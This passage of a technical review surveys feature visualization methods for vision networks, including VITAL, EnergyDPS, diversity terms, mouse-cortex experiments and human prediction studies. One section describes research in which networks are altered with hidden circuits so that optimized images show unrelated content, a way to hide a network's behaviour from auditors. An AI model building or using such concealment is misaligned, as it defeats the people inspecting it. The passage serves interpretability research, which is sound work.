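Sorting a channel's activations discards their positions but keeps their values. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 at four positions in the references. A new image with one activation of 8 and three of 0 has a loss of 0 wherever the 8 occurs. An image that repeats the pattern at all four positions, with activations of 8, has a loss of (3 × 64)/4 = 48. The ordinary channel objective would score the repeated pattern higher, by 32 to 8. But because VITAL sorts each channel separately, the loss does not directly measure which features belong next to each other. This may be one reason Görgün and colleagues found that their method, like the others, does poorly with complex spatial arrangements.

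To compute the relevance weights for an internal neuron, VITAL works backwards from that neuron and divides its activation among earlier neurons according to their contributions. The same calculation can start from a weighted combination of neurons, so VITAL can also visualize directions such as those found by the concept-extraction method CRAFT.

VITAL's loss contains no term for the target's own activation, so the reference photographs largely determine what the image shows. If most photographs of a fish also show an angler's hands, the loss rewards hands, whether or not the classifier uses them. VITAL therefore shares some of the weakness of dataset search. Relevance weighting can remove content like the hands, but the main class experiments did not use it.

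Four of the five networks assigned at least 99.8 percent of VITAL's class images to the intended class, and the fifth assigned 89.6 percent. ResNet50 assigned all of the images from an older method, DeepInversion, to the intended class, and they had a better FID than VITAL's (36 against 59). Yet CLIP recognized only 30 percent of them, less than half of VITAL's share, so a good FID does not guarantee a recognizable picture. Görgün and colleagues also acknowledge that FID is aligned with VITAL's objective, since both compare features with those of photographs. CLIP provides a more independent test, but they chose the settings and ran all the methods themselves. VITAL took about 40 seconds to produce a class image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, and two to three minutes to visualize an internal neuron.

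### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of maximizing

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of the chosen unit. They look for the distribution q that has an average activation of at least m and otherwise stays as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

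q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

where β sets the strength of the preference for high activations and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A small example shows how this differs from keeping every image above a cutoff. Suppose there are only three kinds of image.

| Kind | Natural share | Activation | Share with a cutoff at 1 | Share with β = log 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 0% | 29% |
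| B | 9% | 1 | 90% | 32% |
| C | 1% | 2 | 10% | 39% |

The cutoff and the exponential rule both select images with an average activation of 1.1. Most of the images the cutoff keeps are barely above it, and the KL divergence of its selection from the natural distribution is 2.30, compared with 1.51 for the exponential rule. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exponential rule is never worse on this measure at the same average. However, 29 percent of the images it selects do not activate the unit at all, because the rule guarantees only a high average and not that each image shows something the unit responds to.

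To draw such images, EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise from a random image in many small steps. At each step t, the program does the following:

1. The diffusion model estimates the finished picture, x̂₀, from the current noisy image xₜ.
2. It carries out its normal denoising step, giving x′.
3. The program computes the derivative of the unit's activation on x̂₀ with respect to xₜ.
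4. It sets the next image to x′ + ζₜ β ∇s(x̂₀), where ζₜ is a step size.

This only approximates the formula. Exact sampling needs a correction for each noise level, which is generally impossible to compute, so EnergyDPS uses the activation on the estimated image instead. In the experiments, the program also switched off guidance whenever the activation exceeded a cap.

Zhou and colleagues tested 100 latents from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3, an image encoder. They adjusted each method so that its images activated the latent about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP and 6.78 on NRQM, two automatic ratings of image quality, while the MACO baseline scored 0.42 and 4.49. Four people also rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. All four rated EnergyDPS higher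 than MACO on average, by margins ranging from 0.13 points for one rater to 2.55 for another.

This comparison has two problems. First, the paper describes its MACO baseline as optimizing pixels directly, whereas the 2023 method optimizes phases under fixed magnitudes, so the baseline may not be the same method. Second, a rating of image quality will tend to favour a diffusion model even when the model adds irrelevant content. When Zhou and colleagues substituted a diffusion model trained only on faces, which is a poor prior for 100 assorted latents, QualiCLIP fell to 0.48 but NRQM fell only slightly, to 6.74. The experiments did not include VITAL, so they don't show which of the two newer methods is better.

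### Why the strongest image may not be typical

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a weak image prior to visualize TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of a video network. They optimized still images for seven visual regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. They avoided learned generators because a face in the image might then have come from the generator rather than from TRIBE v2.

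Their images had only 64 × 64 Fourier components and no colour. The program minimized

−(mean prediction in the target region) + (mean prediction elsewhere) + 0.001 ‖S‖²

where S holds the Fourier components. The second term discourages images that excite the whole cortex. All five runs for the face area produced parts of faces, such as eyes, noses and jaw outlines. Since neither the prior nor the starting noise contained faces, this is good evidence that the model associates the region with them. A scene-selective region gave only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as scenes.

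| Image | Predicted activation of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image scored about four times as high as the photograph. Both scores are a model's predictions, and nobody showed the images to people in a scanner. The comparison is also between the best of five optimized images and a single photograph, and another photograph might have scored much higher than 0.080. Some gap is expected anyway, because the optimizer searches a far larger set of images than cameras have recorded.

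A high score did not guarantee a clear picture either. The colour version reached 0.343, almost the same as the grey one, but had fine adversarial texture over the face. The run with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like image, and Bladon and Bent replaced one image in their main figure with the clearest face they had obtained. They recommend choosing examples by looking at several runs, which gives recognizable pictures but lets the researcher's expectations influence the choice.

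Even a perfect model of natural images would not make the best-scoring image typical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but practically every real sequence has about 400 tails. Zhou and colleagues make the same point with a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. Its peak is at zero, but samples lie at a distance of about √d, and the chance of falling within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64). For 1,000 dimensions, this is less than 10⁻⁶¹. Maximizing s(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so it can return an image quite unlike samples from that distribution.

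The content of the images can also change with the activation. For one latent in DINOv3, EnergyDPS images with low activations showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings became more varied. A researcher who saw only the images with the highest activations would probably name the latent "tennis ball" and miss its response to the court.

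## Showing several kinds of input for one direction

The DINOv3 latent that responds to both tennis courts and tennis balls has at least two facets, or visibly different kinds of input that activate it. A single optimized image can easily show only one facet, so researchers have looked for ways to make several usefully different images for the same unit or direction.

### What one picture leaves out

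*Feature Visualization* gives two examples from GoogLeNet. The single optimized image for unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images together and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. Photographs that activate the unit are broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to those of dog fur. Similarly, a set of images for unit 9 in layer mixed5a showed that it responds to several types of ball that look quite different.

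Running the optimizer again from new random noise often fails to reveal the other facets. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using two kinds of cell from the brain's visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and angle, but only when the light and dark bands fall in the right places. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the bands fall. In a model of a complex cell, every position of the bands gave more than 80 percent of the maximum response, but one position gave a slightly stronger response than the rest. Four of six runs from random noise ended at that position. The resulting picture looks just like one for a simple cell, so it doesn't show that the complex cell also responds to the other positions.

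### Starting from groups of photographs

Early methods used real photographs to find the facets. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) studied the output classes of an ImageNet classifier. Its last three layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected: each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Layer fc8 produces the class scores. The researchers grouped each class's photographs by their activations in fc7, which gave different "styles" of object, such as two styles of pool table.

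For the next step, Wei and colleagues kept the class score as the objective and used each style only to choose which fc7 neurons could contribute to it. "Feature Visualization" summarizes this step differently, as optimizing for the centre of each cluster. Suppose a class score is the sum of four fc7 neurons, and that one style activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates neurons 3 and 4. An ordinary optimizer would push up all four and mix the styles. With the mask (1, 1, 0, 0), only the first two neurons count. A mask is cruder than a cluster centre because it ignores how strongly each neuron activates, so the activations (9, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 9, 0, 0) have the same mask.

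The resulting pictures differed in scale, angle, colour and content. Wei and colleagues also got different styles with masks that switched off a random half of the neurons in fc6 and fc7, so variety in the pictures is weak evidence that the clusters match real divisions in how the network represents a class.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, left both the network and the objective alone and changed only the starting image. For a class neuron, their procedure is as follows:

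1. Record the fc7 activation vector of each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the class.
2. Reduce each vector from 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most, and then to two with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
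5. Run ordinary activation maximization from each of the ten blurry averages.

For the "grocery store" neuron, this gave images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The colours were also more natural than in earlier work, probably because the average gives the optimizer a rough layout to fill in. Nguyen and colleagues chose many of the published examples by hand to show the variety, so readers can't judge from them how often the method succeeds.

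The starting image influences the result but does not determine it. When optimization started from images of stuffed or cut-open peppers, it produced whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with the class, or that whole peppers are so common that the optimizer moves towards them from almost any starting image. A whole pepper is consistent with both explanations, so the result does not show whether the network lacks the association or the search is limited.

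The clusters are similarly ambiguous. Several facets of the "fishing reel" neuron differ mainly in their background, which may be white, dark, ocean blue or forest green. The clustering uses all the information fc7 encodes about a photograph, including information that doesn't affect the neuron. It also returns ten clusters however many facets the neuron has, and Nguyen and colleagues left the true number as an open question.

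### Adding a diversity term

A researcher can also show several kinds of input without clustering, by drawing many samples from a learned generator. "Feature Visualization" describes this as working very well but being a bit tricky. *NeuroInspect* (2023) makes a separate picture of the same neuron for each of several classes, by adding a class term to the neuron's activation in the objective. Giving the class more weight makes the pictures clearer but lowers the neuron's activation somewhat. A picture may also contain parts of the class that don't contribute to the neuron's activation.

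Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a simpler approach, which was to add a diversity term to the objective. Their term comes from work on artistic style transfer, which copies the style of one picture onto the content of another. It summarizes each image by a Gram matrix, G, with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

G(i, j) = Σ h(p, i) × h(p, j), summed over all positions p

An entry is large when both channels are strongly active at the same positions. The diversity term writes each matrix as a long list, vec(G), and compares the lists for every pair of images a and b:

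C = −Σ Σ [vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)] / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖), summed over all a and all b ≠ a

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Because of the minus sign, maximizing C makes the images less similar.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, and two images produce the following activations.

| Image | Position 1 | Position 2 | Channel totals | vec(G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
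| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The channel totals are the same, so a term that compared only totals could not distinguish the images. But the channels are active at different positions in image A and at the same position in image B. The cosine between the two images' Gram matrices is 2 / (√2 × 2), or about 0.71, so the diversity term counts the images as partly different. Swapping the two positions in image A leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so the term does not reward moving an object from one side of the picture to the other.

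The same arithmetic shows how unrelated content, such as the misplaced eyes mentioned earlier, can get into the pictures. Suppose the target unit depends only on channel 1, and two images both have the activation vector (1, 0) at each of two positions. Their cosine is 1. If the optimizer adds a pattern to the second image that raises channel 2 to 1 at both positions, the Gram lists become (2, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2), and the cosine falls to 0.5. This improves the objective without changing the target unit's activation.

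Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also found that the differences could be unnatural. For the ball unit, a person might want one picture of a football and another of a golf ball or a tennis ball, but the term does not favor dividing the images that way. They thought methods based on photographs, such as Wei and colleagues' method, could separate facets more naturally, though such methods may reveal less about how a network will behave on different data.

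### One varied feature or several features

Even a good set of images can leave it unclear whether a unit responds to one feature or several. The ball unit seems to respond to one varied but coherent feature, and unit 55, whose images include cats and cars, seems to respond to several, but many units are harder to classify.

Nguyen and colleagues found such cases when they applied their method to hidden neurons in fc6 and fc7, using the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that most activated each neuron. The images for one fc6 neuron looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that most activated it included turtles and divers, but also sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Even when the optimizer started from an average of faces or cars, it produced something like a turtle with goggles. For another neuron, the optimizer produced a yellow dog whether it started from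 a white photocopier or a truck.

They considered several explanations. The clusters might have been impure, the neuron might really combine unrelated concepts, or it might respond to something the photographs share, such as a circular outline resembling goggles. Two attribution methods did not settle the question. Different starting points led to the same image, but this does not show that the neuron has only one facet, because Cadena and colleagues' model of a complex cell behaved in much the same way.

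*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a polysemantic neuron more strictly. Two distinct concepts must each produce a large activation, and changing those activations must affect the model's behaviour associated with both concepts. Optimized images can provide evidence for the first condition but not for the second. The definition also depends on when two concepts count as distinct. Golf balls and footballs are different concepts, but "ball" covers both. A broad name can easily make a mixture sound coherent. Nguyen and colleagues suggested "something underwater" for the neuron with the turtle and the diver, but that name doesn't cover the trucks.

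Some researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* splits a neuron's embedded examples into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and gives a higher score the more the two sums differ in direction. In a user study, this score worked better than one based on how much more coherent the examples became after the split. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes an index for quickly ranking candidate neurons for slower methods that trace the circuits feeding them. Researchers can use either score to find neurons worth examining, but they must still decide how high the score must be for a neuron to count as polysemantic.

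*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) deals with the clustering problem more directly, in language models. It multiplies each entry of the neuron's input by the neuron's weight for that entry, and clusters the products. For a neuron with weights (1, 1, 0), the inputs (5, 0, 9), (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) all give a sum of 5. The first two have the same products, (5, 0, 0), so they fall into one cluster, and the third falls into another. A background that the neuron gives no weight, like the 9 here, can no longer create a facet. But if an entry of the input is itself polysemantic, unrelated examples could still fall into the same cluster.

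Once a researcher has separated the concepts, they can make an image for each one. Görgün and colleagues give examples for polysemantic neurons, showing several VITAL images next to the single image from MACO.

### Measuring diversity in early layers

Cadena and colleagues tested whether a diversity term reveals more than random restarts do. They maximized

Σ s(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

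where s is the unit's activation, P is the probability of the image under a learned model of photographs, and d is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer. The last term uses only the two most similar images in the set, so the optimizer has to keep separating whichever pair is currently closest.

A sum over all pairs, as in the Gram-matrix term, can instead favour near-duplicates. Suppose the Gram lists of four images can point anywhere on a 90-degree arc between two facets. If they point at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, the average cosine between pairs is 0.60. If two point at 0 degrees and two at 90, the average is 0.33, so the Gram-matrix term favours this second set even though it shows only the two extremes. A term based on the closest pair would favour the evenly spaced set, because the smallest angle in the second set is zero.

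For each unit, the researchers tried a range of values for λ and kept the largest one that left the average activation above 90 percent of its maximum. In one early 256-channel layer of the classifier VGG-19, this made the smallest distance between images two to 100 times as large as with random restarts. The increase was much smaller in a network with the same architecture but random weights, so the units' ability to respond strongly to different images comes mostly from training. The factor of 100 may overstate the gain, because restarts that all reach nearly the same image have a smallest distance near zero, and any real variety then looks like an enormous increase.

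The images also suggested two types of unit. Texture detectors responded to a pattern, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Shape detectors responded to a pattern, such as a circle, only in a particular place, but its size and colour could vary. To test for texture detectors, Cadena and colleagues optimized a larger texture so that crops from anywhere in it would excite the unit. This worked for many units in VGG-19 but for practically none in the early layers of ResNet-50, although both networks had learned the same task. Ordinary maximization would probably not have revealed this difference.

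The results also show a drawback of the channel objective, which optimizes the same detector at every position. One unit responded to a circular pattern in the top right of its patch, with rays pointing to the bottom left. With the channel objective, the picture became a field of slanted edges and the circle disappeared.

### Diverse images for neurons in the mouse brain

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of diverse images so far in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to make images and showed those images to the same mice on another day.

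For each neuron they first found the most exciting input, the single image with the highest predicted response. They then made 20 "varied exciting inputs", also known as diverse exciting inputs, by minimizing

(1/n) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r* is the response to the most exciting input, and d is the distance between two images' pixels. An image with 70 percent of the maximum response has a penalty of 0.15, while images with 85 and 100 percent both have a penalty of zero. Once an image reaches 85 percent, the optimizer gains nothing by exciting the neuron further and can concentrate on making the images different.

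Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75 percent of the response to the most exciting input, fairly close to the predicted 85 percent. The researchers also showed the mice several kinds of comparison images.

| Images | Response relative to the varied images |
|---|---|
| Random changes to the most exciting input | 55% |
| Photographs similar to the most exciting input | 63% |
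| Crops of one texture across the whole image | 31% |
| Texture in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% |

The images in the first two rows were closer to the most exciting input, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were, but they excited the neurons less. This shows that the neurons tolerate particular changes rather than any small change. The last two rows test a hypothesis suggested by the varied images, that many neurons need a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view but accept any crop of a certain texture in the other part. Images built to that description worked nearly as well as the originals, which supports the hypothesis.

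Ding and colleagues also searched 41 million patches of photographs for ones that would strongly excite the neurons. Only 0.006 percent of the patches reached 85 percent of the maximum predicted response, and only 37 percent of neurons had more than 20 such patches. These patches resembled the optimized images but were less diverse. For most of these neurons, even a very large collection of photographs would have shown less of the variety of images that excite them.

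The same study comes closest to directly comparing diversity terms. For 97 neurons, the researchers replaced the distance between pixels with a measure of how differently the whole population of neurons would respond to two images. They also tried a separate method, in which a small network turns points on a continuous scale into images and a penalty makes the images from distant points look different. The new images resembled the original set for the same neuron more than the sets for other neurons, and they were comparably diverse.

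This suggests that the findings do not depend on a particular diversity term, but it does not establish which term is best. The test was fairly easy to pass, since images only had to resemble the right neuron's images more than another neuron's, and it relied on the model's predictions without new recordings. The comparison also left out the Gram-matrix term. No study appears to have compared that term with a minimum distance, or with clusters of photographs, on the same units of an artificial network. Neither Cadena and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues measured whether diverse images help people predict what a unit will respond to, which requires experiments with human participants.

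## Tests of whether the pictures inform people

An image can look realistic and still mislead people about what a unit detects. A more direct test than realism is to show people images for a unit and ask them to predict its response to a new input. The main experiments use a forced choice, in which the participant sees reference images for one unit and must then pick which of two new images, called queries, excites the unit more. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on average.

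The scores are easier to interpret with a simple model in which a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses between two options in the rest. The accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time would know the answer in 60 percent of the trials, and at 60 percent accuracy that share would fall to 20 percent.

### Choosing between two photographs

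In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they describe as the first such experiment on a network's intermediate layers. They used InceptionV1 and made their optimized images with the recipe and channel objective from *Feature Visualization*. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels in nine layers, from mixed3a to mixed5b. The researchers picked 36 of the channels at random and the other nine because they looked easy to interpret.

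For each channel, participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited it and nine that had the opposite effect. The references were optimized images in some blocks of trials and ImageNet photographs in others, and some blocks had no references. The two queries were always photographs, taken from a set of 50,000 ranked by activation. One ranked around 100th, and the other was in the bottom 20.

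Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 percent of trials with optimized images and 92 ± 2 percent with photographs (the margins are two standard errors). Without references, they were close to chance. Under the guessing model, they knew the answer in 64 percent of trials with optimized images and 84 percent with photographs. They were more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

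The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline. One objection is that photographic references have an unfair advantage when the queries are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural inputs. That is a good reason to use photographs as queries, but participants may still have matched colours or scenes without working out what the channel detects.

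A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied the number of references. The 13 participants with no background in the field did about as well as the 10 experts.

| Experiment | References | Optimized images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second | One strongest | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

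Accuracy for optimized images was ten points lower in the second experiment than in the first with the same number of references, while accuracy for photographs hardly changed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later repeated a shorter version of the first experiment online with 260 participants, who scored 65 ± 3 percent with optimized images and 84 ± 3 percent with photographs. The advantage of photographs is well supported, but 82 percent is the highest of several estimates for optimized images. Even the lower estimates may be too high, because the queries came from opposite ends of the activation range, and two photographs with similar activations would be harder to tell apart.

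Hand-picking the channels made little difference, which suggests that published examples are not much easier to understand than ordinary ones. For some channels, though, accuracy differed greatly between optimized images and photographs. For one channel in mixed4d, four of the ten participants answered correctly with optimized images and nine with photographs, and for one in mixed5b the numbers were reversed. These were the most extreme of 45 channels with ten answers each, so chance probably exaggerated the differences.

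### The diversity term in these experiments

Borowski and colleagues added a diversity term whenever they made more than one optimized image of the same kind, so going from one image to nine changed both the number of images and how they were made. The rise from 64 to 72 percent also includes the effect of adding the weakest images. To isolate the term's benefit, researchers would need to compare nine images made with the term to nine made by restarting the optimizer from different noise, for the same channels.

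The same change in presentation raised accuracy by 18 points for photographs but only 8 for optimized images. The extra optimized images apparently gave participants less new information than the extra photographs did, even with the term that pushes the optimized images apart.

The diversity term may sometimes do harm. One channel in mixed3a seemed to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The photographs showed this clearly, but the lines in the optimized images seemed to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues suspected that the diversity term contributed, along with optimization settings that they had not adjusted for each layer. If so, the term had varied the direction of the lines, which is the property that the channel detects.

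### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine references for a channel and two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy excited the channel more. A program had tried every position for the square and kept the two that left the channel's activation highest and lowest. Because both copies showed the same scene, participants could not solve the task by matching whole scenes to the references. A person who has learned from the references that a channel responds to dogs' heads should know that covering the head will reduce its activation more than covering the grass.

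The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. Each of the five conditions had fifty online participants, and each person saw only one type of reference.

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine optimized images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred outside the most exciting patch | 66–67% |
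| None | 60 ± 3% |

Every type of reference was significantly better than none, and the types did not differ significantly from one another. The combination of photographs and optimized images, which many researchers recommend, did no better than either alone.

Two rules achieved part of the small improvement over 60 percent without using references or any information about the channel. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible gave 63 percent, as did always choosing the version that covered the region with the least variation in its pixels. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants.

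Photographs lost their advantage in this task, perhaps because a general resemblance between a reference and a query no longer indicated the answer. Alternatively, the task may have been too hard to reveal differences between references. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two positions of the square produced very different activations, but in many trials they did not.

### The human test of MACO

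In 2023, Fel and colleagues used a similar task to test MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency in the image and optimizes only the phases. They recruited 191 people online and analysed the answers of 174, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each participant saw optimized images from the older Fourier method, MACO images with or without a transparency mask over the less important areas, or no reference images. Each unit had four images, and each participant completed 57 trials.

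The units were 19 output classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot, in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The researchers also changed the position of the covering square after a pilot study with 42 people. In the pilot, they had put it where it left the activation highest, as Zimmermann and colleagues did. That position was often in the background, and participants without references were right 83 percent of the time. In the main study, one square covered the most important area for the class and the other covered a different object or another part of the same object.

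Fel and colleagues report differences in log-odds, where the log-odds of an accuracy p are log(p/(1 − p)). A difference of 0.69 doubles the odds of a correct answer. The last column of the table shows the accuracies these differences would give if people without references scored 60 percent, as they did in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues.

| References | Log-odds compared with none | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if 60% without references |
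|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than the Fourier method and than no references. The mask did not help significantly, and the estimate was higher without it. The Fourier method's advantage over no references was not statistically significant, but its size, 0.26 in log-odds, was close to that in the earlier experiment, where the increase from 60 to 67 percent is a difference of 0.30. In both studies, the older images helped only a little.

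This is the best evidence that changing the image prior can make optimized images more useful to people. It does not show that MACO images are better than photographs, because no group saw photographs. The task also differed from explaining a hidden neuron because it used output classes, which have ready-made names that hidden neurons lack. A participant who recognizes a peacock in the optimized images knows what to look for in the queries, but the word "peacock" might have helped just as much.

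### Networks altered to mislead

These experiments measure what people learn from the images. Separately, an image could be clear and convincing but unrelated to what the unit normally does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which this happens.

Their first method adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose F is the activation of the original unit for feathers and D is the activation of a unit for doughnuts. The researchers trained a detector, E, that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by feature visualization. With ReLU(x) standing for the larger of x and 0, and k for a large constant, the circuit computes

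B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 100, a photograph of feathers gives F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1. B is then 0 and C is 8, so the new unit A has the same activation as the feather unit. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and B equals D. The optimizer therefore produces an image of a doughnut, even though A responds only to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit across the whole output layer and gave every class another class's picture. They could also replace the pictures with an arbitrary image, such as the *Mona Lisa*. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent because the detector was right 99.5 percent of the time.

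Their other method needs no detector. They added units to a layer of ResNet-50 that stay at zero for photographs and become active only when the activation is unusually high. Optimized images typically produce activations that high, so the added units determined the result of the optimization, and the pictures for all 512 units in the layer were nearly the same. The network's accuracy did not change.

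These results matter for audits because a company could hide a network's behaviour from a regulator who relied on optimized images. They do not show that ordinary training produces misleading circuits, but the second method exploits a gap that also exists in unaltered networks. Borowski and colleagues found that their optimized images almost always activated channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When they stopped the optimizer at the photographs' activation level, the images had low contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. An optimized image may therefore show how a unit behaves at activations that no photograph produces.

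### A check on an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary InceptionV1 processes optimized images in the same way as photographs. They made images for its output classes and recorded the activations these produced in earlier layers. They then measured the rank correlation between the activations for an optimized image and those for photographs of the same class, and rescaled it as

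(s − b) / (a − b)

Here s is the correlation between optimized images and photographs of the class, a is the correlation between different photographs of the class, and b is the correlation between photographs of different classes. The value is 1 if optimized images of cats resemble cat photographs as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if they resemble cat photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

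The values stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the images do not explain how the network processes natural inputs.

The measurements show that an image can strongly activate the "cat" output without producing the activations that cat photographs usually produce in earlier layers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to trace how the network recognizes cats. It is less clearly a problem for someone who only wants to know what the output unit responds to. An image containing only the decisive features of a cat would lack the usual sofas and lawns, and would differ from photographs in early layers for that reason alone. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in simple features such as edges, but expect more similarity in layers that respond to parts of objects.

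The test also covered only output classes and one method of making images. Photographs that strongly excite a unit pass almost by definition. Images from VITAL should also do well, since VITAL directly matches the activations of photographs. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an image isolates what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues present the test as necessary but not sufficient.

### What a maximum can guarantee

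The same paper cautions that knowing where a function reaches its highest and lowest values usually isn't enough to determine its other values. For example, suppose a unit sees only two pixels, a and b, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It might compute 0.9a + 0.1b or 0.1a + 0.9b. Both formulas reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so feature visualization would give the same two pictures for either one. But if only pixel a is white, the activation is 0.9 under the first formula and 0.1 under the second.

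A person predicting a new input's activation can always guess the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two pictures guarantees a smaller error. The pictures cannot even guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results still hold if the network was trained to minimize its errors on a data set. Guarantees become possible only with strong extra knowledge, such as that the function is a straight line with a single input.

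The proof shows that a misleading function exists for every set of pictures, but not that training is likely to produce one. Participants in the forced-choice experiments did better than chance because the units they saw were not arbitrary functions, and because people already know a lot about dogs, stripes and fur. The proof is also no reason to prefer photographs, since Geirhos and colleagues note that it extends to the photographs with the highest activations. A sample of inputs with low, medium and high activations would reveal more about the rest of the function, though it could not rule out every misleading function either.

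Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. They advise researchers to combine it with other methods, including dataset examples.

### Causes, correlates and unusual inputs

Defenders of optimized images argue that these experiments may not reveal a weakness of photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs cannot easily show which of the two a unit detects. If eyes alone are enough to activate the unit, an optimized image need not include a face. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert stated this strongly in 2017: "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations."

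The covering task tested this claim directly, and optimized images did no better than photographs. But the test was coarse. The square's sides were 40 percent as long as the image's, so it covered 16 percent of the area, which is often enough to hide both the eyes and much of the face. Optimized images might still help people distinguish causes at a finer scale. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limited the test's precision, and they suggest more complex changes to the image for future work.

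The argument also depends on the image prior, since a strong prior can add the face back and a weak one can leave the eyes hard to recognize. Separating a cause from its correlates is useful only if people can then identify the cause, and the measured benefit of the older images was small.

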